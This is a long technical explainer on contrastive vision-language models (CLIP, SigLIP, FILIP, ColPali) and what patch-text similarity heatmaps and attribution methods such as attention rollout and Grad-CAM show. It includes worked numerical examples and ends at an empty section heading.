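# What localisation maps and token-wise similarity maps show about the features of contrastive vision-language models

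## What contrastive training aligns and what a heatmap is asked to show

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Training adjusts them to give a picture high similarity to its own caption and low similarity to other pictures' captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. SigLIP, a later family of models from Google DeepMind, uses the same approach with a different loss. Such models can sort images into categories for which they had no labelled examples and find pictures that match a description. Larger systems that answer questions about pictures also use them to process images.

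The training pairs contain no boxes or outlines to mark where in a picture the named thing is. Researchers can still make a heatmap for a given word by computing one number per region of an image and colouring the image by those numbers. If the hot area for the word "bird" covers a bird, whether that is evidence that the model has learned what birds look like depends on which numbers went into the map and how training affected them.

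In a hypothetical example, a model gives a high score to a photograph of a bird sitting on a lake paired with the caption "a bird on the water", mostly because of the lake. This is plausible because water is good evidence for the bird if most training pictures of this kind of bird also show water.

### From photograph to vector

Radford and colleagues tried both convolutional networks and vision transformers as the image encoder. Heatmaps built from patch tokens require the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for image classification. The encoder cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $M = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches has 196 patches, of which the bird might cover thirty and the lake a hundred.

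The encoder flattens each square into a list of 768 colour values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a patch token, a vector that represents the square. It adds a position embedding to each patch token, which is a learned vector for the square's place in the grid, because later layers would otherwise have no information about where the square came from. The encoder also puts a learned vector called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image, at the front of the sequence.

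All 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the "Base" size. Each layer begins with self-attention. Every token $i$ produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the layer compares each query with all the keys:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m} e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The output $o_i$, a weighted average over the whole image, is added to token $i$. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. A small network then transforms each token separately. After the last layer, CLIP keeps only the class token and projects it linearly. The result is the pooled embedding of the image, and information about the bird or the lake can affect the score only through this vector.

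### The caption, the score and the loss

The text encoder is also a transformer. It splits the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker token at each end. Through attention, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so in "a bird on the water" the token for "bird" contains nothing about the water. The end marker comes last, so it can receive information from the whole caption. CLIP takes the end marker's final vector, normalises it and projects it into the space of the image embeddings.

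With $\mathbf{x}$ for the pooled embedding of image $I$ and $\mathbf{y}$ for that of text $T$, the image-text score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(I,T) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}$$

Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs and scores all $N^2$ combinations of image and caption. Of these, $N$ are real pairs and $N^2-N$ are mismatches. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which comes to about a billion combinations per step. The loss is

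$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,t\,s(I_i,T_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,t\,s(I_i,T_j)}}+\log\frac{e^{\,t\,s(I_i,T_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,t\,s(I_j,T_i)}}\right]$$

The first fraction compares image $i$ with every caption in the batch, and the second compares caption $i$ with every image. The scale $t$ is learned, starting at about 14 and capped at 100. At the cap, a small lead in score is decisive. With three captions in the batch, a score of 0.30 for the right one and 0.20 for each of the others gives the right caption a share of 99.99 per cent. At the starting value of $t$, the same scores give it about two thirds. Adding the same amount to every score in the batch does not change the shares, so a CLIP score of 0.25 means little without the scores of the other captions.

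Anything in the picture that distinguishes its caption from the rest of the batch can lower the loss. If the other captions are about sofas, streets and cakes, the lake does this as well as the bird does. A batch of 32,768 will probably contain other lakes, in which case the water alone won't identify the right caption, but it will still rule out most of the others. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the words of each caption and found this inefficient, so they switched to the easier problem of deciding which text "as a whole" belongs to which image. In their comparison, switching from predicting a caption's words (as an unordered set) to matching whole captions made learning four times as efficient. But no term in the loss measures whether each word is matched to the right part of the picture.

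SigLIP drops the competition. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each of the $N^2$ combinations as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,s(I_i,T_j)+b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is $1$ for a real pair and $-1$ for a mismatch. The learned offset $b$ starts at $-10$ and $t$ at $10$, because mismatches vastly outnumber real pairs. An image and a text with a cosine of zero therefore start with a match probability of about 0.00005, close to the true rate of one in 32,000 for a batch of 32,000 pairs. (The paper's typeset equation gives $b$ the opposite sign from its pseudocode. The pseudocode fits the starting value, and *BiCLIP* (2026) also writes the score with $+b$.) Both losses count a second photograph of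 a bird on a lake as a mismatch for the first one's caption, even though the caption fits both. Zhai and colleagues call the underlying assumption "noisy and imperfect".

SigLIP also pools differently. In the code that Hugging Face publishes, the image encoder has no class token. A learned query attends over all the final patch tokens, and a small network turns the weighted mixture into the pooled embedding. For text, the code reads the vector at the last position, much as CLIP reads its end marker, but without the one-way restriction, so the token for "bird" can carry information about the water. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) describe a successor with the same architecture and write that it uses attention pooling for both images and text. The Hugging Face code does not pool text this way. This matters for maps drawn from single text tokens, because attention pooling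 would feed every final text token into the loss, while the code feeds in only the last one.

### What the loss leaves free

Only $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the two losses. For CLIP, contrastive training therefore does not use the patch tokens of the final layer, as Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment*. Replacing all 196 of them with noise after that layer would change neither the score nor the loss. The same holds for every final text token except the end marker.

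In SigLIP, the final patch tokens feed the pooled embedding, so the loss depends on them, but only through their mixture. Suppose for simplicity that the pooling has one head with weights $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and values $v_1, v_2, \dots$. Adding a vector $\delta/a_1$ to the value of a patch on the lake and subtracting $\delta/a_2$ from the value of a patch on the bird leaves the sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$ and the loss unchanged, but it changes a map drawn from the individual vectors. A real network cannot make such changes freely for each image, because the same parameters compute every token of every image.

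Contrastive training still affects patch tokens, because pixels can reach CLIP's class token only through the patch tokens of earlier layers. *TraceCLIP* (2026) bases its method for recovering local information on that path. As Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) write in *LeVLJEPA*, contrastive objectives supervise the features of single tokens "only as a byproduct". Khosla, T V and colleagues (2026), in *T-REN*, and *SuperCLIP* (2025) likewise attribute a weak match between local features and language to image-level training.

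The lack of a direct constraint on patch tokens may be only part of the reason contrastive training produces worse ones. Kuhn and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on the same 92 million pairs with CLIP's objective, SigLIP's, and their own, which has each modality predict the other's embedding and uses no mismatched pairs. Theirs did better on segmentation, which relies on patch tokens, while the contrastive objectives did better at classifying images from text alone. A simple classifier on the pooled image embedding did about equally well with all three, so models with similarly good pooled embeddings can differ in the quality of their patch tokens. But their objective also acts only on a class-token embedding and puts no direct constraint on patches. The missing constraint therefore explains why good patch tokens aren't guaranteed, but not why contrastive training in particular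 produces worse ones.

Some later models add the constraint. SigLIP 2 trains a text decoder on the unpooled patch tokens, and for the last fifth of training it also hides half of the patches and has the encoder reproduce a teacher network's features for the hidden patches. Other methods leave the encoder unchanged and compute the score differently. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) compares each text token with its best-matching patches, a form of late interaction.

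### A token is not a record of its square

Even with a direct constraint, a map would be hard to read square by square for a second reason. The token at the bird's position starts out as the pixels of the bird, but every attention layer adds a weighted average of the other tokens, a process usually called token mixing. Attention output is a sum over tokens, but *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) states that it can be split into the contributions of separate places only if each incoming token came from a single patch, with no influence from the others. In an ordinary vision transformer, this condition holds only for the first layer.

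Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches, and that the average attention distance grows with depth. The most direct test of this mixing, in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), used a vision transformer trained with category labels, not CLIP. The researchers applied the classifier that normally reads the class token, without retraining, to one final patch token at a time. Even a token from the corner of the image was often enough to identify an object in the middle. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation images averaged 75.75 per cent with a single patch token and reached 80.16 per cent at the best position, compared with 84.20 per cent with the class token.

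They also ran the patches through the first eleven layers without a class token, then added one at the twelfth, using the same token for every image. Accuracy was still 78.61 per cent, so the class token must gather most of its information from the patches in the last layer. Before that, tokens seemed to stay fairly local. For example, one unit in layer 5 responded to gravel, and in a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road it was active on the stones but not on the lizard.

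Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the final tokens hold "roughly identical information", which seems too strong. Two tokens can both hold enough to name the category and still differ in many other ways, and *SWAT* (2021) notes that position embeddings and the running sums between layers preserve the tokens' spatial arrangement through repeated mixing. A token can also hold information about its position. When *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) tested plain white, plain black and random-noise images, the patch tokens selected by its method still clustered at the left and right edges, although the images contained no objects.

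In the example of the bird on the lake, a hot square on the bird therefore has at least two possible explanations, which look the same on the map. The token there may match "bird" because of the feathers in that square, or because attention has brought in information about the water around it.

### Three claims

When a heatmap for "bird" highlights the bird, someone may use it to support any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

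Localisation is the claim that the response lies on the object. To check it, one compares the map with a hand-drawn outline of the bird. This comparison does not use the image-text score, so the invented model could easily pass it.

A claim of grounding is stronger, because it means that the word is tied to that content and that the response changes when either of them changes. Replacing "bird" with "bicycle" should move the heat off the bird, and painting out the bird should remove the heat for "bird". A map that only marks the most conspicuous thing in the picture would do well on localisation in photographs of a single animal, but it would also mark the bird for "bicycle". Zhao and colleagues give a small illustration with the caption "Beer and bananas are prepared for dinner on Tuesday." The highest value on the map was 0.2092 for "bananas" and 0.1147 for "beer", against 0.0356 for "dinner"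 and 0.0167 for "Tuesday", neither of which matches anything visible in the picture. This is one picture, chosen to make the point, and the contrast is in the heights of the peaks, so a display that stretches each map to its own full colour range would hide it.

Faithfulness is the claim that the marked content produces the score. Testing it requires changing the image and running the model again. In the invented model, covering only the bird hardly changes the score, but covering only the lake makes it drop. The feature in use is therefore water, where a feature is a property of the input that the model represents and that affects its output. Attribution maps, which divide responsibility for the score among image regions, are meant to establish this claim directly.

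Real vision transformers can use backgrounds. Ghiasi and colleagues masked the labelled object in ImageNet pictures and found that vision transformers classified what was left better than convolutional networks did. This result does not establish how much the background counts when the object is also visible, as in the lake photograph.

Some of these claims can be true of a picture while others are false. A map drawn from CLIP's final patch tokens uses vectors that don't enter the score. It could highlight the bird for "bird" and nothing for "bicycle" even if the score depended on the lake. In that case, a map that highlighted the lake for "bird" would be faithful to the model, though it would fail any comparison with an outline of the bird. Water would be a spurious cue because it appears with birds in the training pictures but isn't part of what makes something a bird.

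## How similarity maps between patches and words are computed

The simplest heatmap for CLIP shows how similar each final patch token is to a text embedding. Computing this patch-text similarity map requires running each encoder once. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) calls it the most direct explanation of CLIP because, unlike other methods, it doesn't need gradients (derivatives of the score). However, CLIP's score doesn't use those patch tokens, and the same paper reports that CLIP's raw maps are often reversed, with the background brighter than the object.

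### From patch tokens to a coloured picture

*Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) derives the map from CLIP's score by replacing the class token with the patch tokens. The steps below are for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph divided into 16-pixel patches.

1. Project the 196 final patch tokens into the space of the text embeddings, with the matrix that CLIP trained for the class token.
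2. Normalise each projected patch token $\mathbf{p}_j$ and the text embedding $\mathbf{y}$ to length 1.
3. Multiply them. The product $m_j = \mathbf{p}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}$ is the cosine similarity of patch $j$ and the text.
4. Reshape the 196 cosines into a 14 by 14 grid.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring values.
6. Min-max normalise the result, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
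7. Colour it, for example from blue at 0 to red at 1, and lay it half-transparent over the photograph.

As a formula, steps 4 to 6 are

$$\mathbf{M} = \text{norm}\big(\text{resize}(\text{reshape}(m_1,\dots,m_{196}))\big), \qquad \text{norm}(u) = \frac{u-\min u}{\max u-\min u}$$

Enlarging the map adds no information. With 32-pixel patches, only 49 cosine similarities cover 50,176 pixels, so the smooth outline of a high-similarity area comes from the interpolation.

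To map a whole prompt such as "a photo of a dog", one uses the text embedding from the end marker; to map each word, one uses the final vector of each text token. In *What does CLIP see per token?*, Khan and Lee (2026) compute word maps this way for CLIP ViT-B/32. They average the maps from 25 shifted copies of the image and set every value below a fitted threshold to the map's minimum, which leaves a flat background.

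It is easy to read too much into maps for single words, because a CLIP text token contains no information about the words after it. Khan and Lee report that, for the prompt "a woman with her dog and cat", the word "with" gives a focused heatmap "bridging the woman and her pets". But the token for "with" depends only on the start marker and "a woman with", so the words "dog" and "cat" can't be the reason if the heatmap covers the pets. The prompt "a woman with an umbrella" would give exactly the same map for "with" on the same photograph.

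### A worked example

Take a hypothetical photograph with four patches, which show a dog's head, its body, some grass and some sky. The cosines with four words are:

| Word | Head | Body | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| "grass" | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| "a" | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| "cat" (absent) | 0.235 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.215 |

For "dog", the lowest value is 0.21 and the range is 0.05, so min-max normalisation turns the row into 1, 0.8, 0 and 0.2. For "cat", the lowest value is also 0.21 but the range is only 0.025. Normalisation gives the same four values, so the two maps look identical. This happens because each "cat" cosine is half the "dog" cosine plus 0.105, and min-max normalisation gives the same result for any two maps when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. It also gives every word a patch at full brightness,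 even words that name nothing in the image.

A shared colour scale would restore part of the difference between the maps. If both run from 0.21 to 0.26, "dog" keeps its values while "cat" drops to 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0.1, so the brightest patch for "cat" is half as bright as the brightest for "dog". A viewer could then see that the response to "cat" is weaker, but could not conclude that the image contains no cat, because no cosine value separates present from absent. A shared scale also doesn't make words comparable if some have higher cosines with patches in general. For example, with all four words on one scale from 0.20 to 0.26, "cat" on the head is 0.58 and "a" on the sky is 0.5.

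This choice is often a software default. The heatmap tool described in *Interpretability*, a documentation page for the widely used embedding model library Sentence Transformers, scales colours to each map's own range by default. Users can instead pass a shared range so that the maps of several words "render proportionally".

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) rescales differently, drawing maps on a 7 by 7 grid from a convolutional CLIP. For each patch, it divides the values for all concepts by the largest absolute value, subtracts their mean and sets negative results to zero. This compares concepts within each patch, whereas min-max normalisation compares patches for each word. For the "dog", "grass" and "a" rows above, the procedure gives "dog" values of about 0.10, 0.09, 0 and 0.01. Replacing "dog" with "cat" gives "cat" values of 0.04, 0.04, 0 and 0. The map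 for the absent word is now visibly weaker, but each word's map depends on which other words are in the list.

### FILIP's late interaction

Researchers compute the token-wise similarity table for CLIP after training. In *FILIP*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021) made the table the basis of training. FILIP has the same two encoders as CLIP, but it projects all the tokens into the shared space and computes the image-text score from their similarities. They adapted this approach, called late interaction, from ColBERT, a text search method. The encoders still work separately, so a search engine can store its image vectors in advance.

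Let $\mathbf{p}_1,\dots,\mathbf{p}_{n_1}$ be the image tokens and $\mathbf{w}_1,\dots,\mathbf{w}_{n_2}$ the text tokens, all of length 1. FILIP has two scores:

$$s^I = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{k=1}^{n_1}\max_{r}\;\mathbf{p}_k\cdot\mathbf{w}_r, \qquad s^T = \frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{r=1}^{n_2}\max_{k}\;\mathbf{p}_k\cdot\mathbf{w}_r$$

The image-to-text score $s^I$ takes each patch's highest similarity to any word and averages these values over patches. The text-to-image score $s^T$ is the average over words of each word's highest similarity to any patch. Training uses $s^I$ in the half of the contrastive loss that compares one image with many captions, and $s^T$ in the half that compares one caption with many images.

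Suppose the text is "dog", "grass" and "a". The best matches of the four patches are 0.26, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23, so the image-to-text score is 0.245. The best matches of the three words are 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23, so the text-to-image score is 0.243. The two scores differ more when the text describes little of the picture. If "dog" is the only word, the text-to-image score rises to 0.26 because the head matches it well, while the image-to-text score falls to 0.235 because the grass and the sky now have only "dog" to match.

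Every patch's best match counts towards $s^I$, however poor it is. If the vectors of the other words stay the same, an extra word can therefore raise the image-to-text score but never lower it. Without "a", the best match for the sky is "dog" at 0.22, and the score is 0.2425. Adding "a" raises the score to 0.245, although the word refers to nothing in the sky. Yao and colleagues found that FILIP classified images better when the prompt ended in a phrase containing "it", such as "I like it." They speculate that "it" also aligns with the patches of the object, but they report no test of this. The cause may instead be similar to the effect of "a", since an extra token that matched any patch well could also change the scores.

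Padding tokens were a problem for the same reason. Captions in a batch differ in length, so the shorter ones end with meaningless filler tokens. ColBERT counts these tokens in the score, but Yao and colleagues left them out because they hurt performance. They speculate that padding tokens also learn textual representations, and training then aligns patches with them instead of with real words. In the example, a padding token with a cosine of 0.24 to the sky would displace "a" as the best match. Yao and colleagues also replaced ColBERT's sum over tokens with an average, because a sum grows with caption length and made training less stable.

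Late interaction slows training and uses more memory. In a test on eight graphics cards, a training step took 1.31 seconds with CLIP's loss and 2.85 seconds with the full table of token similarities, and memory use nearly doubled. Shorter vectors, lower numerical precision and a filter that kept only the best-matching quarter of the tokens in each image and each text cut the time to 1.39 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed, but the filter left the tokens with the weakest matches, which probably include much of the background, out of the score at that step.

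FILIP's display also differs from a heatmap. Instead of using a colour scale, it labels each patch with the position of its best-matching text token and highlights the positions that belong to the class name. The four patches in the example would be labelled "dog", "dog", "grass" and "a". If "cat" replaces "dog" and the other rows stay the same, the labels become "cat", "cat", "grass" and "a". Like min-max normalisation, the display hides how high the similarity is.

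### Which score the table explains

FILIP's score is an average of some of the table's entries, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each patch. In the example, the score of 0.245 is the sum of 0.065 from the head, 0.0625 from the body, 0.06 from the grass and 0.0575 from the sky. The sky's match with "a" contributes almost as much as the head's match with "dog".

Comparing captions is more informative. Replacing "dog" with "cat" lowers the image-to-text score from 0.245 to about 0.234, and the whole drop comes from the head patch (0.00625) and the body patch (0.005). If the scores were multiplied by 100, the cap on CLIP's multiplier, the softmax would give the "dog" caption about three times the probability of the "cat" caption. So a difference that is not visible in either kind of display can determine which caption scores higher, and the table shows which patches produce it.

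However, a complete "dog" map contains entries that neither score uses, such as the 0.21 on the grass. The decomposition also attributes the scores only to tokens, and because of token mixing, the 0.065 from the head is not necessarily the contribution of the pixels there.

For CLIP, the same table doesn't decompose the score. CLIP computes its score by multiplying the class token's embedding by the end marker's, and the table contains neither. The twelve cosines for "dog", "grass" and "a" could occur with a CLIP score of 0.15 or 0.30. Khan and Lee describe their table as "decomposing the global CLIP score", but their method discards the class token and the end marker before computing the table, and their formulas never add the entries up to the score. Their maps do well against annotated objects, which is evidence for localisation but not for decomposition of the score.

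Training also gives no direct reason to expect meaningful entries, since CLIP's loss does not constrain these tokens. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) reports that CLIP's text tokens attend excessively to the start marker. The start marker comes first, so its vector is the same for every caption, and words that take much of their content from it may differ less from one another than expected. A map that uses the end marker's embedding for the whole prompt avoids the problem on the text side, since training did shape that vector.

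Xiao (2025), in *Text-Image Global Contrastive Alignment and Token-Patch Local Alignment*, works out a case in which the table would explain a global score. If the embedding of the image is the plain average of $K$ patch vectors $\mathbf{v}_k$, and that of the text is the plain average of $M$ token vectors $\mathbf{u}_m$, then

$$\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathbf{u}_m\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathbf{v}_k\Big) = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m}\sum_{k}\mathbf{u}_m\cdot\mathbf{v}_k$$

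and the score is the average of all the entries, 0.224 in the example. Neither CLIP nor SigLIP pools this way. Even with plain averages, the identity holds for the raw products and not for a table of cosines, which rescales every vector separately.

Xiao, who works at Jina AI, wrote the post after an engineer there made token-patch heatmaps for the company's CLIP-type model. Some looked convincing, with "moon" and "branches" on the right patches, but he calls the maps a "heuristic visualization" and the local alignment a side effect of global training. He suggests the alignment could arise because a word and a kind of patch occur together in many training pairs, or because self-attention gives distinctive patches a consistent representation that helps the global match. Both explanations are plausible, but he doesn't test them. His claim that late-interaction models ensure a meaningful association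 between each text token and the relevant image regions is too strong, because the training objective only rewards high best matches for the right pairs, and a match between "a" and the sky counts as much as any other.

### The displays in FILIP and Wukong

Yao and colleagues compare FILIP's patch labels with those of CLIP ViT-B/32 for four ImageNet classes, using a grid of 7 by 7 patches. They report that FILIP correctly labels all the patches on a small white butterfly and finds balloons and lifeboats of different shapes and in different places. For "electric locomotive", it matches some patches to "electric" and others to "locomotive". They write that CLIP "can not correctly align" patches with words.

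Yao and colleagues call the comparison fair because the two models are the same size, but they don't claim that the training data matched. This FILIP model was trained on about 26 million pairs from a filtered subset of YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr images, and the released CLIP on a different set of 400 million pairs. Because CLIP had more data, the amount of data alone is unlikely to explain FILIP's better result. The kind of data could have contributed, as could FILIP's additional training techniques, such as altering images and translating captions into another language and back. A better comparison would have used the CLIP-type baseline that Yao and colleagues trained on the same subset for their accuracy tests. Adding late interaction alone raised that baseline's ImageNet accuracy from 30.4 to 34.3 per cent, but they don't report patch labels for it.

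The display also puts CLIP at a disadvantage. The prompt "a photo of a balloon." has eight tokens, including the full stop and the start and end markers, and only "balloon" counts as correct for a patch on the balloon. If CLIP's patches matched the end marker best, they would count as wrong, even though CLIP's score uses the end marker to represent the whole prompt. CLIP's failure on this test is therefore hardly surprising, and it doesn't show how well the patch tokens would match the embedding of the prompt.

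Gu, Meng and colleagues (2022) applied the same display to Chinese models in *Wukong*, their paper on a dataset of 100 million Chinese image-text pairs. They picked six classes at random from a Chinese version of ImageNet, which is better than choosing the ones that look best, but they don't say how they picked the photographs within each class. Both models shown were trained with late interaction. One used a vision transformer with a 16 by 16 grid, and the other used Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, with a 7 by 7 grid. The finer grid outlined a hummingbird well and picked out a small second church in the corner of a photograph. Gu and colleagues left out models with a global score because, they say, FILIP's paper had already shown that such models lack this ability. The evidence against CLIP in both papers therefore comes from the same four classes.

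Wukong's image encoders were frozen, so training changed only the text encoder and the new projections. The Swin encoder had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs and never from captions. It still produced patch labels on the object, so its patch tokens must already have differed between object and background in a way a text encoder could learn to match. But the photographs shown also came from ImageNet classes, so the result may not hold for things the encoder had no labels for.

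The test in Wukong is easier than FILIP's because the text is the class name alone, without "a photo of a". A two-character name gives four tokens, including the two markers. Two of the four count as correct, so random labels would be right on half of the object's patches. The display uses the image-to-text score, which includes the markers, so a background patch can match one. Only the text-to-image score leaves them out.

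Examples like these show that a model trained with late interaction, and without any boxes or outlines, can produce patch labels that follow an object in at least some photographs. They don't show how often this happens, which would require a count over many images. They also don't distinguish grounding from a tendency to mark whatever stands out, because every photograph appears with its own class name. Neither paper reports the obvious control, which would be to give the balloon photograph the prompt "a photo of a lifeboat." and check whether the labels still follow the balloon.

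The accuracy gain from late interaction is also less certain than FILIP's figures suggest. Gu and colleagues trained CLIP-style and FILIP-style models on the same Chinese pairs and compared their average accuracy on ten classification datasets. The CLIP-style model scored higher with the smaller vision transformer (63.5 against 58.1 per cent) and the larger one (72.6 against 68.6), but slightly lower with Swin (69.6 against 70.3). *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* (2024) reports that FILIP was "highly unstable to train" from scratch across many settings, which lowered its performance.

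### Late interaction in current use

Late interaction has become common in document search, where the images are scanned pages and the text is a query. The model that started this line, *ColPali* (2024), runs page and query through a vision-language model with SigLIP as its image encoder and keeps a vector of 128 numbers for every token. As *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes it, a page becomes a grid of 32 by 32 patches, or 1,024 vectors. The score is

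$$\text{score}(q,p) = \sum_{t=1}^{|q|}\max_{u}\;\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{p}_u$$

where $\mathbf{q}_t$ are the vectors of the query and $\mathbf{p}_u$ those of the page. This is FILIP's text-to-image score with a sum in place of the average, and it has no counterpart in the other direction. That suits search, since a page shouldn't lose points for content that the query doesn't mention, and the sum does no harm when all pages compete for the same query. The price is storage. *Beyond Patch Aggregation* (2025) puts it at about 262 gigabytes for a million pages, and reports that merging patches down to about a third keeps roughly 97.8 per cent of the retrieval quality.

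Heatmaps for these models use the trained similarities, so they can explain the score better than CLIP's maps, depending on how the similarities for different words are combined. By default, the Sentence Transformers tool adds up the similarities of all query tokens at each patch. Its documentation warns that the result is not an attribution of the score, "which counts only each query token's single best patch". For the dog photograph, the sums are 0.70 for the head, 0.68 for the body, 0.66 for the grass and 0.65 for the sky. The body is the second-brightest patch, but it contributes nothing to the text-to-image score because the head matches "dog" better. The sky is the darkest patch, although its match with "a" contributes 0.23 of the total score of 0.73.

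Special tokens cause a second mismatch. According to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction* (2025), ColPali follows ColBERT and pads the query with special tokens that count towards the score, which FILIP avoided. Sentence Transformers advise users to remove such tokens before drawing a map because they distort it. Removing them makes the map easier to read but leaves out part of what produced the score.

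*Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* points out that ViDoRe, the standard benchmark for these models, evaluates how well they rank whole pages. Good search results therefore don't show that the matches are in the right place on the page. A model could find the right page through a heading even if the passage that answers the query has low similarity scores. The location of the matches matters for the paper's own method, which uses patch similarities to retrieve regions within a page.

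Other papers use token-wise similarities from models trained without late interaction and make weaker claims about what they show. *UNMATCH* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) looks for photographs that appear with misleading claims. It computes the cosines between all patch tokens and text tokens of a frozen SigLIP and treats them "as cross-modal affinity features rather than calibrated grounding probabilities", since SigLIP's training never linked words to regions. As in FILIP, it finds the best match in both directions, from patches to text tokens and from text tokens to patches. It does this on grids of 14 by 14, 7 by 7 and 2 by 2 cells. For each direction on each grid, it records the mean similarity of the best matches, the lower quartile and the shares above 0.25 and 0.50. Adding the difference between the two means on each grid gives 27 numbers, which go into a small classifier together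 with the pooled embeddings.

The cosines depend on how photographs and claims are paired. When Li and colleagues gave true claims the photographs of other true claims, the average best match fell from 0.432 to 0.329. But a random photograph usually shows something unrelated to the claim, which is easier to detect than a misleading caption on a relevant photograph. On the real task, with 838 pairs from the fact-checking site Snopes, the classifier reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over true and false pairs) of 69.8, against 67.9 with the global features alone. This gain of 1.9 points is small. A control that kept the classifier but replaced the 27 numbers with zeros scored 66.0, so the two baselines without this information differ from each other by as much as the apparent gain. Li and colleagues also never check which patches supplied the best matches, so the result supports using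 these similarities as a rough measure of fit between a photograph and a claim, but doesn't show whether a given word matched the right region.

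## How the image-text score is traced to image regions, and whether deletion tests agree

CLIP's score depends on the class token's final vector. That vector comes out of a dozen or more layers of attention and small networks, so the score can't be divided exactly among image regions, and every attribution method has to simplify. The methods also hold different things fixed when measuring a region's contribution, so they can disagree about the same photograph even when none of them contains a mistake.

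### Attention weights and rollout

The map that is easiest to compute shows the attention weights of the last layer. The weight $a_{\text{cls},j}$ is the share of patch $j$'s value vector in the class token's last attention output, and averaging over the heads gives one number per patch. This calculation doesn't use the text, so a photograph gets the same map for "bird" as for "bicycle". Raw attention can therefore show where the class token gathers information, but it can't explain why one caption scores higher than another. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that attention in CLIP is typically extremely sparse, which leaves most of the map dark.

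Raw attention also ignores token mixing in the earlier layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to account for it by multiplying the attention matrices of all $L$ layers:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbf{1} + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(l,h)}\Big)$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$. The identity matrix $\mathbf{1}$ stands for the part of each token that the layer carries over unchanged. The map is the class token's row of $R$.

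Suppose the class token takes 0.7 of its content from the bird's token and 0.3 from the water's. One layer earlier, the bird's token took half of its content from the water, and the water's token took a tenth of its content from the bird. Rollout then gives the bird 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38 and the water 0.62, although raw attention favoured the bird. Rollout shows where the class token's content came from if every layer only averages its inputs. It leaves out what the value vectors contain, so a patch that lowers the score for a caption can receive as much weight as one that raises it.

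### Grad-CAM

Derivatives of the score bring the text in. Grad-CAM, a method from 2017 for convolutional networks, takes the features $x_{j,c}$ in one layer, where $j$ is the position and $c$ the channel. It averages the derivative of the score over all positions to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the weighted channels at each position:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{j,c}}, \qquad m_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \alpha_c\,x_{j,c}\Big)$$

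CLIP's final patch tokens don't affect the score, so their derivatives are all zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the previous layer's output. The resulting map shows which tokens contain features that would raise the score if the whole image had slightly more of them, with the rest of the network held at its current state.

In their examples, Grad-CAM highlighted points unrelated to the text, and they conclude that a vision transformer's layer features are unsuitable for this kind of method. The averaging step may be part of the reason, because how much a patch's features affect the score depends on how strongly the class token attends to that patch, and averaging over positions discards this information.

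### Gradient-weighted attention

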